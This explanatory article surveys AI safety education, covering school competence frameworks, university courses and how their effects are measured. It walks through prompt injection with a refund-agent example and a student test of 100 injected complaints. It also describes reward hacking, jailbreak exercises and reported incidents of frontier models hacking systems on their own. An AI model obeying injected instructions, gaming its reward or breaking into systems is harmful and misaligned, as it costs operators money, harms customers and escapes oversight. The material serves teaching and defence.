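# Teaching AI safety to students and future engineers

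## What AI safety education is and how it is meant to work

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through faults, misuse or goals their designers did not intend. AI safety education is the teaching of that subject in schools, universities and independent programmes. Most of its advocates propose teaching future engineers about the risks of AI before they start work, so that they will look for those risks while a design is still easy to change.

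Several groups have proposed AI safety education. In *Beyond Prompting* (2026), Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen call it a core competency because many students use generative AI long before they meet the idea of AI safety. Ghosh and Coppola pursue the same goal through an ethics course in *Empowering Engineering Graduates to Contribute towards Designing Safer Generative AI Tools* (2025). In Stuff's *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI* (2024), Erin Cech and a fellow researcher at the University of Michigan call the people who design and test AI the public's "first line of defence". Yet about a third of the engineers they cite said they had never had training in public welfare, as students or at work. China's national *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2025, English text distributed by the European standards project SESEC) also calls for AI safety education to develop in parallel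 with AI as a discipline.

Much of the reasoning comes from older branches of engineering. *Safety Engineering*, a chapter in the textbook AI Safety Book, draws general lessons from the management of aircraft and nuclear power plants and applies them to AI. Whether students can learn these lessons in a classroom and whether they still apply them at work are separate questions.

### Safety, ethics, literacy and security

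According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), researchers who met at the University of Pennsylvania found no single concise definition of "safety" in use. Some meant that a system stays within set limits, such as a drone not hitting the ceiling. Others meant that it resists attackers, or that it can communicate its expected behaviour and limitations to the people around it. They did agree that harm depends on context. For example, a robot that spills water may be a danger in the home of someone who needs assistance but is a nuisance in a laboratory.

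An imagined case shows how AI safety differs from AI ethics, AI literacy and computer security. An online shop installs an AI agent, a program that can write replies and also take actions such as paying refunds. AI safety covers whether the agent might advise a customer to keep using an overheating charger. AI ethics is the study of the values, rights and social effects at stake in AI, such as fairness and privacy. It covers whether the shop may let the agent favour customers who write fluent English. AI literacy is the general knowledge a person needs to understand, use and judge AI systems. A customer shows it by checking the warranty before trusting a confident reply. Computer security protects machines, networks and data from intruders. The shop would need it to keep thieves out of its customer database even if it had no AI.

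These fields overlap, and course titles often don't show what a teacher covers. The distinctions still matter when weighing evidence, because a good result from an engineering-ethics class or a secure-programming course applies to AI safety teaching only by analogy. Tan and colleagues offer a usable definition of AI safety teaching, in which students learn to recognise common failures, plan simple evaluations (tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves) and propose practical remedies. They treat ethics as complementary but distinct.

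### Three ways the shop's agent can fail

Suppose the developers train the agent by trial and reward. The agent tries out replies, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The developers want the agent to solve problems, but solved problems are hard to count, so they award one point for each closed complaint. Solving a complaint takes ten minutes, while closing it with a polite apology takes one. The agent can therefore earn 6 points an hour by solving complaints or 60 by apologising, and training pushes it towards apologies. The reward is misspecified because it counts closed complaints, which are a poor measure of solved problems. This is a failure of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers and users intend.

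In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that a language model will read. This can work because the model receives both its operator's instructions and a customer's message as text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from information. For example, a customer could write in a complaint that the manager has already approved a full refund and that the agent should pay it now. If the model treats this as an instruction, the agent pays the refund without the attacker stealing a password or altering any code. Prompt injection is as much a security problem as a safety problem, and it becomes more serious with every action the agent is allowed to take.

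The agent can also fail when there is no attacker and the reward is sound. It was trained on complaints about late parcels and wrong sizes. When a customer writes that a charger from a faulty batch is smoking, the agent matches the message to the most similar complaint in its training data and offers a ten per cent voucher. Engineers call this problem distribution shift, meaning that the inputs in use differ from the inputs in training. Participants in the NSF workshop gave rain and fog as examples for computer vision, and said that in medicine each new patient may lie outside the training data.

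Different AI safety problems need different remedies. Developers can correct a flawed scoring rule, restrict what an agent may do in response to text from untrusted sources, or have the agent refer uncertain cases to a person. A student who has learned only that AI can be dangerous will not know which remedy to use.

### Who the teaching is for

For the general public, safety is one part of AI literacy. *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education* (2025), a review of published teaching studies, distinguishes functional literacy, roughly the ability to use AI tools, from critical literacy, the ability to question them. In one activity it describes, students use the image generator DALL-E and then reflect on what it taught them about targeted misinformation. The hope is that students will know when to distrust an image generator, without needing to know how to repair one.

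Future engineers need more, although few will ever have "safety" in their job title. They will put AI into payment systems, hospital software and online shops, and the proposal's success depends on what they do there. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on computing degrees suggested a "breadcrumb strategy" of small practical exercises on ethics and responsible AI in many courses across all four years. A related method is the embedded module, a short ethics or safety lesson within an ordinary technical course.

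Future safety specialists will mainly work on studying these failures or writing policy about them. Some enter the field through a fellowship, which is a selective, mentored research programme that usually lasts a few months. MATS, which runs one, says its purpose is to train "the next generation of AI safety researchers and founders". Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, call student groups one of the most common routes into the field, though they were recruiting founders for such groups at the time.

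China's framework addresses all three audiences. It asks for wider public awareness of AI risks, safety teaching alongside AI teaching, and support for top specialists. These audiences are easy to confuse in argument, but success with one is little evidence of success with another. For example, public distrust of chatbots does not lead programmers to write better tests, and having fifty excellent researchers does not mean that the code of every online shop gets checked.

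### From a lesson to a safer system

The proposal depends on six successive steps. A student attends a lesson on prompt injection (exposure) and can afterwards explain how the attack works (knowledge). She comes to see preventing it as part of an engineer's job (attitude). She can write messages that expose the weakness in an agent she has never seen, and can then fix it (skill). Three years later, with a launch date approaching, she tests for the weakness at work without being reminded (behaviour). She finds a flaw, her employer lets her fix it, and the product does less harm than it otherwise would have (safer system).

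Every step can fail, starting with attendance. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, a student organisation, reported that its policy groups ended at about 85 per cent of their starting size and its technical groups at about 50 per cent, even though the participants were volunteers who had applied for a place.

Apathy or despair could give even a well-informed student a reason to do nothing. About a third of the engineering students whom Cech and her co-author interviewed seemed apathetic about ethics training, and described the classes as "just a box to check off". One interviewee thought an engineer's responsibility ends with making the thing and telling people how to use it. In *Failure modes of teaching AI safety*, a lecturer about to teach an AI safety course for the fourth time warns that students may conclude that the problem is too hard, the time too short and the cause lost. The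 lecturer says this has mostly not happened in the course so far.

Skill does not follow automatically from knowledge either. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026) describes an ongoing review of materials from 16 courses, which checks whether teachers tie each social harm to a specific technical mechanism and whether they assess the skills they name. It presents its findings as early patterns, but these checks are useful because a class can discuss unfair or unsafe AI for a whole term without anyone learning where in a system the fault arises.

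Once engineers start work, they are no longer the only ones deciding. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics the Obligation to Design for Safety* recounts that Ford marketed the Pinto, a small car, even though it routinely failed rear-end collision tests. Ford knew of the danger but, under heavy pressure from competitors, did not change the car. Its testers already knew how to run the tests, so teaching them more would probably not have fixed the problem. The NSF workshop participants saw a similar pressure in AI, where companies give safety lower priority because it is hard to turn into revenue.

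Even a conscientious engineer with a supportive employer may build an unsafe system, because the methods have limits. The same researchers note that testing gives no formal guarantee. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement, does give one, but it works poorly for large systems and for requirements that nobody can write as a formula, such as "Do not give dangerous advice."

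Students can be lost at each of the five transitions between the six steps. If, hypothetically, 70 per cent got through each one, about 17 in 100 would reach the end (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168). In reality, the rates would vary and the steps can affect one another. Practice can change an attitude, for example, and a company rule can make an indifferent engineer run the tests anyway. But a strong result at one step does not show that students will get through the later ones.

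### Four levels of evidence

Donald Kirkpatrick, an American specialist in workplace training, devised a four-level scale for evaluating it. Reaction is what participants thought of the training, learning is what they know or can do afterwards, behaviour is what they do on the job, and results are the effects on whatever the training was supposed to improve.

In a hypothetical one-term course on the safety of AI agents, 22 of the 40 students fill in a questionnaire at the end, and 19 say they are satisfied. The university can advertise 86 per cent satisfaction, but if the 18 students who did not respond all disliked the course, the true figure is 48 per cent. Students may also be satisfied because the lecturer was funny or the workload was light.

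To measure learning, the lecturer could set the same test before and after the term or, better, give each student an unfamiliar agent with planted faults and count how many the student finds. Asking students whether they feel they have learned a lot measures only their reaction to the course, even when the questionnaire lists it under learning outcomes. Tan and colleagues relied on a voluntary survey at the end of their own course, and they write that it cannot show that the course caused any gains.

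Changes in behaviour take longer to measure and require a comparison group of similar people who did not receive the training, whose outcomes show what would have happened without it. Suppose that two years on, 60 per cent of graduates test their agents for prompt injection at work, compared with 50 per cent of the comparison group. The difference, called the counterfactual effect, is 10 percentage points. Finding similar people is hard because students who choose a safety course may already have cared about safety. A selective course such as Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026), which requires an assignment before admission and does not guarantee a place, filters them further.

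Results are the hardest to see. Suppose the 40 graduates work on 30 different products, and one product in twenty causes a serious incident in a given year. If the course cut this risk by a third, which would be a remarkable achievement, the expected number of incidents would fall from 1.5 a year to 1. No one could distinguish that drop from chance in a single year, and dozens of colleagues who never took the course also worked on each product.

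The course could therefore have produced the 86 per cent figure whether it made its graduates' systems much safer or changed nothing. Some organisers acknowledge a similar limit in their own scores. Pivotal Research, whose fellows rate its fellowship 8.8 out of 10 for quality, warns that satisfaction scores are easy to game and "not the same as research impact".

### Why interest rose in 2026

In October 2026 the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that student interest in AI safety was "surging", which it later softened to "growing rapidly". Geller (2026), in *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education*, described new classes and professional certificates across the United States. He linked the need for them to recent incidents in which frontier models, the most capable AI models, had hacked into systems on their own. In one case an OpenAI agent targeted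 an Australian government site. Such incidents probably draw students because they make a speculative risk concrete and suggest that there will be paid work in preventing more of them. However, the programmes Geller describes mostly teach AI security, which covers prompt injection better than misspecified rewards.

Firm numbers come from a more distant subject, computer security. Radcliffe (2026), in *Why 20,000 US students are turning to cybersecurity class as attacks mount*, reported in November that more than 20,000 American students had enrolled in the first year of AP Cybersecurity, a college-level course for high schools. The College Board, which runs the course, had projected 15,000 to 16,000. Its own explanation emphasizes jobs, and it counts over half a million open cybersecurity positions in the country.

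Public funding and worry about employment also encouraged AI education. By May 2026 the US government had extended a scheme that pays students' tuition in return for government service to cover AI-focused training, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Adapting CyberCorps SFS to AI Threats Is Key for the Future* (2026). KSL's *At colleges, the AI boom means everyone wants to dabble* reported that students in many subjects wanted AI skills of any kind to stay competitive. Some of the interest in safety predates the break-ins. Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms* reported that a Yale student group focused on long-term AI risks admitted 25 people to its safety fellowship, apparently in autumn 2025, after receiving far more applications.

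## What school pupils are taught about AI risk

School is the earliest place where future engineers could learn to look for the risks of AI, and it also teaches pupils who won't become engineers. International bodies and teachers' groups write competence frameworks, which list what pupils should know and be able to do at each stage. A pupil can learn to use AI carefully, to judge what it produces, or to help design it. Design skills lead most directly to safer systems, but the main frameworks' material on risk is mostly about careful use and judgement.

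### Using and judging AI

The European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that also runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, released the newest framework in June 2026. The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) sets out 19 competences in four domains: Engage with AI, Create with AI, Manage AI and Shape AI. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries gave feedback on the draft. The preface to the German edition, *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), describes the framework as non-binding.

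The first domain contains much of the material on risk. Beginners compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher showed them. At the next level, pupils check AI-generated restaurant tips for a tourist against other sources. Advanced pupils search screenshots of chatbots for features meant to persuade users or hold their attention, such as "streak" counts and overly agreeable replies. The Manage AI domain also covers when not to use AI. In one exercise, the teacher names everyday tasks, and pupils go to one of four corners of the room to show whether they think AI, a person or both together should do each task, or that they are undecided. They defend their choices and switch corners if a classmate convinces them.

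Some of the facts behind these exercises would also be useful to a future safety engineer. The German edition lists them: AI systems carry biases that people can strengthen or weaken during design and testing, the same input can produce different outputs, and it is sometimes impossible to explain how an algorithm works. A pupil who knows that outputs can vary has a reason to test a system more than once.

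The OECD also plans to measure some of this learning in 2029, when PISA will include a test of media and AI literacy. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of the test's framework, lists a wide range of risks, including automated phishing, deepfake fraud, addictive feeds, invented facts and a narrowing of the views people see. The expert group recommends spending a quarter of the test on analysing and evaluating content and another quarter on creating it. The remaining half would cover finding and using information, working with others online, and ethical reflection. "Creating" here mainly means making media, with or without AI, so a pupil could do very well without having thought about how to build a safe AI system.

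Governments watch PISA rankings closely, so the test may influence lessons more than a voluntary framework does. Some education researchers object to it for that reason, arguing that it would make AI literacy a priority before anyone has defined it or shown that schools need it. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues partly concede this, calling AI literacy a relatively new field compared with the established discipline of media literacy. They will also revise their descriptions of low, intermediate and high performance after a pilot study and a field trial.

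### Designing AI

The last domain of the European framework, Shape AI, covers design. Pupils learn to evaluate a system against defined criteria, expected outcomes and test cases. At the advanced level, they write their own criteria, compare how the system performs for different inputs and users, and use the results to propose improvements. This is a small-scale version of what AI safety researchers call an evaluation. In one exercise, each pupil proposes an AI tool and a partner fills in a model card for it, a short document describing a system's purpose and limits. The partner must name both intended and unintended users.

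A more ambitious exercise has teams design or modify a model that uses local environmental data to warn people with asthma about health risks. The teams decide which data to include, how the model makes predictions and how the warnings reach people, then refine the system using feedback. It is a good safety problem because a missed warning can put someone in hospital, and too many false warnings lead people to ignore the alerts.

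Many pupils may never reach the Shape AI domain. The OECD and European Union consider it feasible once pupils have the competences of the other three domains, and they suggest that schools without the technical means look for outside partners. None of the 19 competences covers prompt injection or misspecified rewards. The German edition explains that some systems learn from rewards, but a teacher would have to add how this can go wrong.

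UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, gives design a larger share. Its 2024 competency framework for students has twelve competencies in four strands: a human-centred mindset, ethics, techniques and applications, and system design. In each strand, pupils progress from understanding to applying to creating. The ethics strand moves from safe and responsible use to "ethics by design", or considering ethical requirements from the start of a project.

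Classroom materials tend to stay at the lower levels. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Exploring how well Experience AI maps to UNESCO's AI competency framework* compares the foundation's own lessons with UNESCO's framework. Most of the learning objectives were at the level of understanding, although a surprising number reached the level of applying. The foundation's "AI safety" lessons focus on fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy and security, and mostly fit UNESCO's strands on ethics and mindset. A school can therefore truthfully report that it teaches AI safety even if its pupils have never looked for a fault in a system.

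In the United States, the AI4K12 project organises AI teaching around five big ideas, which GovTech's *Advisory Group Promotes 5 Big Ideas in AI for K-12 Schools* lists as perception, representation and reasoning, learning, natural interaction, and societal impact. The first four explain how AI works, and the fifth addresses harm directly. AI4K12's *Draft Big Idea 5* (2022) includes the principle that developing AI "involves both technical and ethical design decisions", which may affect people differently. This treats harm as partly the designer's responsibility, a useful lesson for a future engineer. But Touretzky (2022), in *finally released*, lists ethical AI, culture, the economy and social good as the four topics for this idea. These headings give little direction to a teacher who wants to cover attacks or unexpected inputs.

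AI4K12 published that chart as version 0.1 and invited comments. To guide the revision of its standards, the American Computer Science Teachers Association (CSTA) has drawn up AI priorities for all pupils. The priorities fall into five categories, one of which, "Ethical AI Systems Design and Programming", combines ethics with programming.

### What China and the United States have done

China has gone further in reserving lesson time. Beijing's education authorities ordered primary and secondary schools to provide at least eight class hours of AI teaching a year from autumn 2025. That comes to at least 72 hours for all AI topics over nine years of compulsory schooling. National guidelines from the same year bar primary pupils from using open-ended content generators on their own.

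A presentation by Fengchun Miao, the lead author of UNESCO's framework, shows Beijing's curriculum for grades 1 to 9 leading to a national AI-related curriculum for grades 10 to 12 and then to university, under the heading "How China produces AI talent?" (Miao, 2026). The curriculum for grades 10 to 12 includes a module on the foundations of AI alongside others on data, information systems and open-source hardware. A system built to produce engineers could be an efficient way to teach them about safety early, depending on how much of the 72 hours goes to the ways AI fails. The 72-hour minimum does not determine that share.

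The US federal initiative began in April 2025 with an executive order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*. It created a White House task force and a national AI contest for students, and directed agencies to seek partnerships with companies and to favour AI in grants for teacher training. By the end of 2025 the task force had met, the contest had opened, and the Education Department had told schools they could spend existing federal grants on AI. None of these measures required schools to teach about AI risk. States and districts control the curriculum, and the order justifies AI education mainly by the need for a skilled workforce and national leadership in the technology.

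### A lesson with a badly trained sorter

The OECD and European Union describe a computer-free lesson on the limits of AI. Pupils first consider why sorting rubbish at random would not work. They then give sorting rules to a classmate playing a robot and watch how the classmate handles pictures that fit none of the rules. Finally, they discuss how a system could use patterns in data to improve its decisions.

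A class with a laptop could take the idea further using Google's Teachable Machine, a free tool that trains an image classifier in a web browser. With invented but plausible numbers, the lesson might go like this:

1. Pupils photograph 50 recyclable items and 50 items of general waste. Of the recyclable items, 45 are plastic bottles and only 5 are metal cans.
2. They train the classifier and test it on 20 recyclable items it has never seen, 10 bottles and 10 cans. It gets 14 right, or 70 per cent.
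3. They count the results separately. The classifier recognised all 10 bottles but only 4 of the 10 cans, a weakness that the overall score had hidden.
4. They add 40 photographs of cans, train the classifier again and test it on 10 new cans. This time it gets 9 right.
5. The teacher holds up an old mobile phone. The classifier knows only two labels, so it has to choose one, and it calls the phone recyclable with 95 per cent confidence. In a recycling lorry, the phone's battery could start a fire.

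The last step is the most instructive. Pupils will probably suggest adding photographs of phones, since more photographs fixed the errors with cans, but that would not help with the next unfamiliar object. They may also suggest that the classifier refer an item to a person whenever its confidence is low, but here its confidence was high. In an hour, the class has seen an example of distribution shift, learned to break down an average, and found that two reasonable remedies fall short.

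### What studies of pupils have found

A few studies have tested whether pupils learn from such lessons. In *Using Explainability to Help Children Understand Gender Bias in AI* (2021), Melsión, Torre and colleagues had 78 pupils aged 10 to 14 use an image classifier with a heat map showing which parts of a picture most influenced its prediction. The pupils' understanding of gender bias improved significantly, and they became better at recognising biased predictions when they could see the heat map.

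In *Can Children Understand Machine Learning Concepts?* (Hitron et al., 2019), children taught a computer to recognise physical gestures. Some children only labelled the training examples, others only evaluated the result, and a third group did both. Tests before and after the activity showed that children needed both parts to improve their grasp of basic machine learning concepts. This suggests that evaluating the system belongs in the lesson even when time is short.

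*Exploring Generative Models with Middle School Students* (Ali, DiPaola and colleagues, 2021) describes four online workshops for 72 pupils in grades 5 to 9, roughly ages 10 to 15. The pupils learned how a generative model produces images and discussed harms such as deepfakes. The researchers found that the pupils came to understand both the technology and its possible harms. The models the pupils studied were much weaker than the ones children use now.

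All of this is evidence of learning on Kirkpatrick's scale, and it makes it hard to argue that 12-year-olds are too young for the subject. But the studies were small, the lessons were short, and the researchers assessed pupils on what they had just been taught. A pupil who can spot a biased prediction during a lesson on bias may not look for one a year later, when nobody has mentioned bias.

No published study appears to follow pupils from a school lesson on AI into later design work. There has hardly been time, since a 12-year-old who took part in a workshop in 2020 turned 18 in 2026. Such a study would also need a comparison group. For now, the claim that school lessons lead to safer systems ten years later is a hypothesis.

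### Teaching teenagers about catastrophe

None of the competences in the European framework covers the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe, such as a pandemic started with its help or a permanent loss of human control. A few independent programmes teach teenagers who apply about these risks. Leaf, a British non-profit, has run Dilemmas and Dangers in AI, an online course for older teenagers. Non-Trivial runs an online fellowship in which teenagers work on a global problem of their choice, and AI is one of the options.

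Such teaching may frighten young people without helping them. Climate change gives some idea of the danger. Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries and found that 59 per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change. More than 45 per cent said these feelings harmed their daily lives. The survey did not measure the effect of lessons, and young people hear about both climate change and AI from many other sources. Still, teachers should have a good reason for adding to a fear this widespread.

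The usual defence of teaching teenagers about catastrophic AI risk is that they will hear the frightening claims anyway, and a teacher can at least offer context and something to do. Research on health campaigns partly supports this. *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong warnings changed behaviour most when people also believed they could do something effective. Without that belief, warnings tended to produce defensive reactions such as denial. By analogy, a lesson on catastrophic risk should include a task that pupils can complete, such as finding and fixing a fault in a small system. The analogy has an important limit, because pupils cannot make a frontier model safe in the way that a smoker can remove much of the danger by quitting.

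The charge of indoctrination is harder to answer. Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and pupils can't easily check what a confident adult tells them. Leaf and Non-Trivial also grew out of effective altruism, a movement that considers AI catastrophe one of the world's most pressing problems and encourages people to choose careers that address it. A course with that background could easily move from explaining an argument to recruiting for a cause, even if its teachers are sincere.

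Leaving the subject out also affects how pupils understand AI risk. Google DeepMind, which builds frontier models, developed the Experience AI lessons with the Raspberry Pi Foundation. If lessons supported by an AI company cover only careful use, pupils could conclude that AI harms people mainly when they use it badly.

In Germany, many teachers handle contested subjects by following the Beutelsbach Consensus of 1976, which forbids them to overwhelm pupils with an opinion and requires them to present as controversial whatever is controversial among scholars and politicians. Teachers who applied it to AI would give pupils the strongest arguments on each side and grade their reasoning, whatever they conclude. The corners exercise from the European framework would suit such a lesson, with labels such as "Likely", "Unlikely" and "Not Sure". No published study seems to have asked teenagers, before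 and after learning about catastrophic AI risk, how worried they are and what they think they can do, though this would be easy to do.

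## How a university course in AI safety is built

University courses can cover much of what the school frameworks leave out, because many of their students can already program and know some statistics. Before designing a course at the Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo, Tan and colleagues read the public syllabuses of AI safety courses at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, and found the same three parts in all of them. Students learn how machine learning and generative models work. They study safety concepts such as alignment, robustness (whether a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). For evaluation work, they design tests, analyse failures and propose remedies.

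Each part of the course depends on the one before. Students can't see why a bad scoring rule is dangerous if they don't know how training works, and they won't test for prompt injection if they have never heard of it.

Courses vary in their mix of topics and practical work. Stanford's CS120, an undergraduate course, concentrates on interpretability, robustness and attacks. At Berkeley, students run their own introduction to AI safety, with readings, written reflections and two or three small coding projects. Carnegie Mellon's course covers distribution shift, privacy, data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules). Comparisons of syllabuses can only be rough. Tan and colleagues, for instance, describe coding projects in Princeton's seminar but rate its technical practice as "limited".

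The Japanese courses that Tan and colleagues found mostly taught ethics and literacy. One at the University of Tokyo covers fairness in hiring, policing and healthcare, and ends with students writing a paper of five to ten pages. Few gave students regular practice in testing a system, so Tan and colleagues designed their own course to provide it.

### Seven weeks at Shibaura

The Shibaura course fits a 14-week semester into seven Wednesday mornings of three and a half hours each. It is for master's and doctoral students in science and engineering, but exchange students, including undergraduates, can join. In 2024, 35 students enrolled. They worked in seven groups and wrote no code. A typical morning had 100 minutes of lectures or invited talks, an hour of group work, and half an hour in which the groups presented their conclusions and questioned one another.

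Weeks 1 and 2 are about machine learning. Students start with how models learn from data and move on to neural networks and early generative models. Their first group discussion includes overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

In week 3, an invited speaker explains how to build a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The class then learns to distinguish outer alignment, which is whether the goal developers set matches what they want, from inner alignment, which is whether the trained model pursues that goal. The shop's agent that apologised instead of solving complaints was a failure of outer alignment, because it did exactly what the score rewarded.

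The midterm comes in week 4. Each team chooses one failure, such as a model inventing facts, and presents the risk, a way to test for it and one or two remedies. A second speaker discusses corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or shut it down.

Week 5 returns to outer and inner alignment in more depth. The groups discuss Constitutional AI (Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles) and ways to steer a model's behaviour. Week 6 covers benchmarks, interpretability tools and governance, and includes a third invited talk, on the safety of agents. In week 7 the teams present their final projects and hand in a report of more than two pages. Attendance counts for 20 per cent of the grade, the midterm for 30 and the final project for 50.

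Because the course admits students with mixed backgrounds, it spends two of its seven weeks on machine learning before safety gets much attention. Even so, Tan and colleagues noticed that students with little experience of machine learning found it hard to contribute until week 3 or 4.

At the end of the course, 19 of the 35 students answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Eleven said they had "sufficiently achieved" the aim on ethics and safety reasoning, five said "somewhat achieved", one was neutral and two said "not at all". Because 16 students didn't reply, the share of the whole class that felt they had at least somewhat achieved the aim could be anywhere from 46 per cent (16 of 35) to 91 per cent (32 of 35).

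The questions about machine learning and its applications produced the same totals: 16 positive answers, one neutral and two "not at all". The students may have learned all three subjects equally well, but the totals would look much the same if students had been rating the course as a whole. There was also no test in week 1, so nobody knows what the students could already do. Tan and colleagues call their design "both feasible and effective", but the survey supports only "feasible".

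In the written comments, which were more useful, students asked for some coding, fewer guest lectures and more specific cases. In response, the teachers plan to add demonstrations of five to eight minutes in which they make a system fail in front of the class. They also plan tests before and after the course and a fixed marking scheme for the reports, which would give them real evidence of learning. One group turned its project into a workshop paper at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. This shows what a keen group can do after seven weeks, but it is weak evidence about the other six groups.

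### Courses in which students run the tests

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, teaches Harvard's graduate course, *CS 2881R* (2025). The course page lists demanding prerequisites, including proofs, probability, basic machine learning and the ability to train a simple neural network. Harvard can therefore skip most of what Shibaura's course teaches in its first two weeks.

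The entry assignment, which Barak calls Homework Zero in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), is open to students from Harvard and MIT. The head teaching assistant writes in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that the 2025 assignment was to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The course attracted 274 expressions of interest, and fewer than 70 students took it.

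Nearly every week, a group of volunteers presented a small experiment related to the lecture. For the session on attacks, the plan was for one team to build a collection of jailbreaks while another measured whether a model resisted them better when it reasoned for longer. Partway through the term, Barak wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that the experiments were working well. The head teaching assistant liked them too, but thought the volunteers should have had clearer guidance and some credit for their work.

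For the midterm, students reproduced one of five published results and added a variation, such as trying it on a different model. The final project was a five-to-ten-page research paper and a poster. Barak arranged funding of up to about $500 per project, though most groups spent much less. For one of the projects on Harvard's website, students investigated subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's hidden trait, such as a liking for owls, from seemingly unrelated data like lists of numbers.

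The first six lectures of autumn 2026 began with an introduction, then covered cyber capabilities, model training, recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI), the economics of AI, and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed score, as the shop's agent did). Recursive self-improvement had moved up from the sixth week to the fourth. In 2025 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini spoke about attacks on AI systems and how to defend against them, and in 2026 he spoke about what AI systems can do as attackers.

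In Harvard's official course evaluation (2025), 35 students gave the course an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. The department's average provides some context that Shibaura's survey lacked. The score still reflects students' reactions, and the students were a selected group. Jay, one of three students who introduce themselves in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, was already helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group. The head teaching assistant doubts that the course would have gone as well with undergraduates, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and didn't mind vague instructions.

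The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) has a more conventional format, which may be easier for other universities to copy. It is a six-credit master's course focused on language models and agents, with a weekly lecture and exercise class. Previous study of machine learning is helpful but apparently not required.

The University of Florida is planning a much larger program, a two-year master's degree in AI safety. According to the university's *Education* page, the degree will combine three certificates of three courses each. The Safe AI certificate will run from risk assessment to "building provably safe systems", and the other two will cover AI's social setting and its governance. Nine courses and a final project with an industrial partner leave room for far more practice than seven mornings do. But most people who will put AI into ordinary products won't take a second degree in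 AI safety.

Brown University reaches students much earlier, through a single lab session in a programming course. In *In the Loop* (2026), students build an agent on their own laptops, give it tools one at a time, and then encounter prompt injection. The handout defines a language model as a function that takes a list of messages and returns text. Students can see the weakness directly because the operator's instructions and the attacker's message are in the same list. The handout also warns that a careless student's agent could delete or upload everything on the laptop. Shibaura's students had asked for roughly this kind of practical work.

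### Textbooks and reading lists

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the textbook whose chapter on safety engineering appeared earlier. It covers catastrophic risks first, then machine learning, the safety of individual systems, safety engineering, complex systems, ethics and governance. This breadth suits a class of students with mixed backgrounds. The online *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* (2025) uses the book and gives beginners a preparatory week of about five hours on its AI chapter. Shibaura spends two mornings, or seven hours, on similar material.

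The AI Safety Atlas, a free online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, is closer to a technical course. It has chapters on evaluations, misspecified goals, interpretability and scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer easily check themselves. The Atlas is probably more useful for a teacher who wants students to design evaluations. Hendrycks is better on why organisations fail to act on known dangers.

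Many advanced courses rely on papers and on lecture notes from other courses. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course based in Toronto, suggests Hendrycks's book alongside lecture notes from Harvard, Cornell and the University of Toronto. In 2025, Harvard assigned recent papers on how companies train their models. New papers keep a course more current than a printed book can, but newcomers may struggle to see how the papers fit together.

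A reading list is also weak evidence of what a class reads. Pisan (2026) admits in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* that neither textbook on the syllabus of an introductory AI course at the University of Washington Bothell shaped the teaching.

### One project from start to finish

In Shibaura's final project, each team must identify a risk and who it could harm, choose a way to test for it, define success, and justify a remedy. A hypothetical team could apply this to the online shop's refund agent as follows.

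1. **Risk hypothesis.** A customer can obtain an undeserved refund by writing in a complaint that a manager has already approved it. The shop would lose money, and honest customers would suffer if it then made refunds harder to get.
2. **Test.** The team writes 100 complaints containing false approvals, some of them disguised as system messages or quoted emails. It also writes 100 honest complaints from customers who are owed a refund.
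3. **Success criterion.** Before running anything, the team decides that at most 1 of the 100 attacks may succeed and that at least 95 of the 100 honest customers must get their money without delay.
4. **First result.** The agent pays 22 of the attackers and 98 of the honest customers, so it fails.
5. **First remedy.** The team tells the agent to ignore any instructions inside complaints. Now only 6 attacks succeed, but the agent has become suspicious and pays only 91 honest customers. It fails on both counts.
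6. **Second remedy.** The team takes away the agent's power to pay. The agent can only request a refund, and a simple program that never reads the complaint checks whether the warehouse has recorded a returned item. If it hasn't, an employee decides. No attack succeeds, and 97 honest customers get their money at once.

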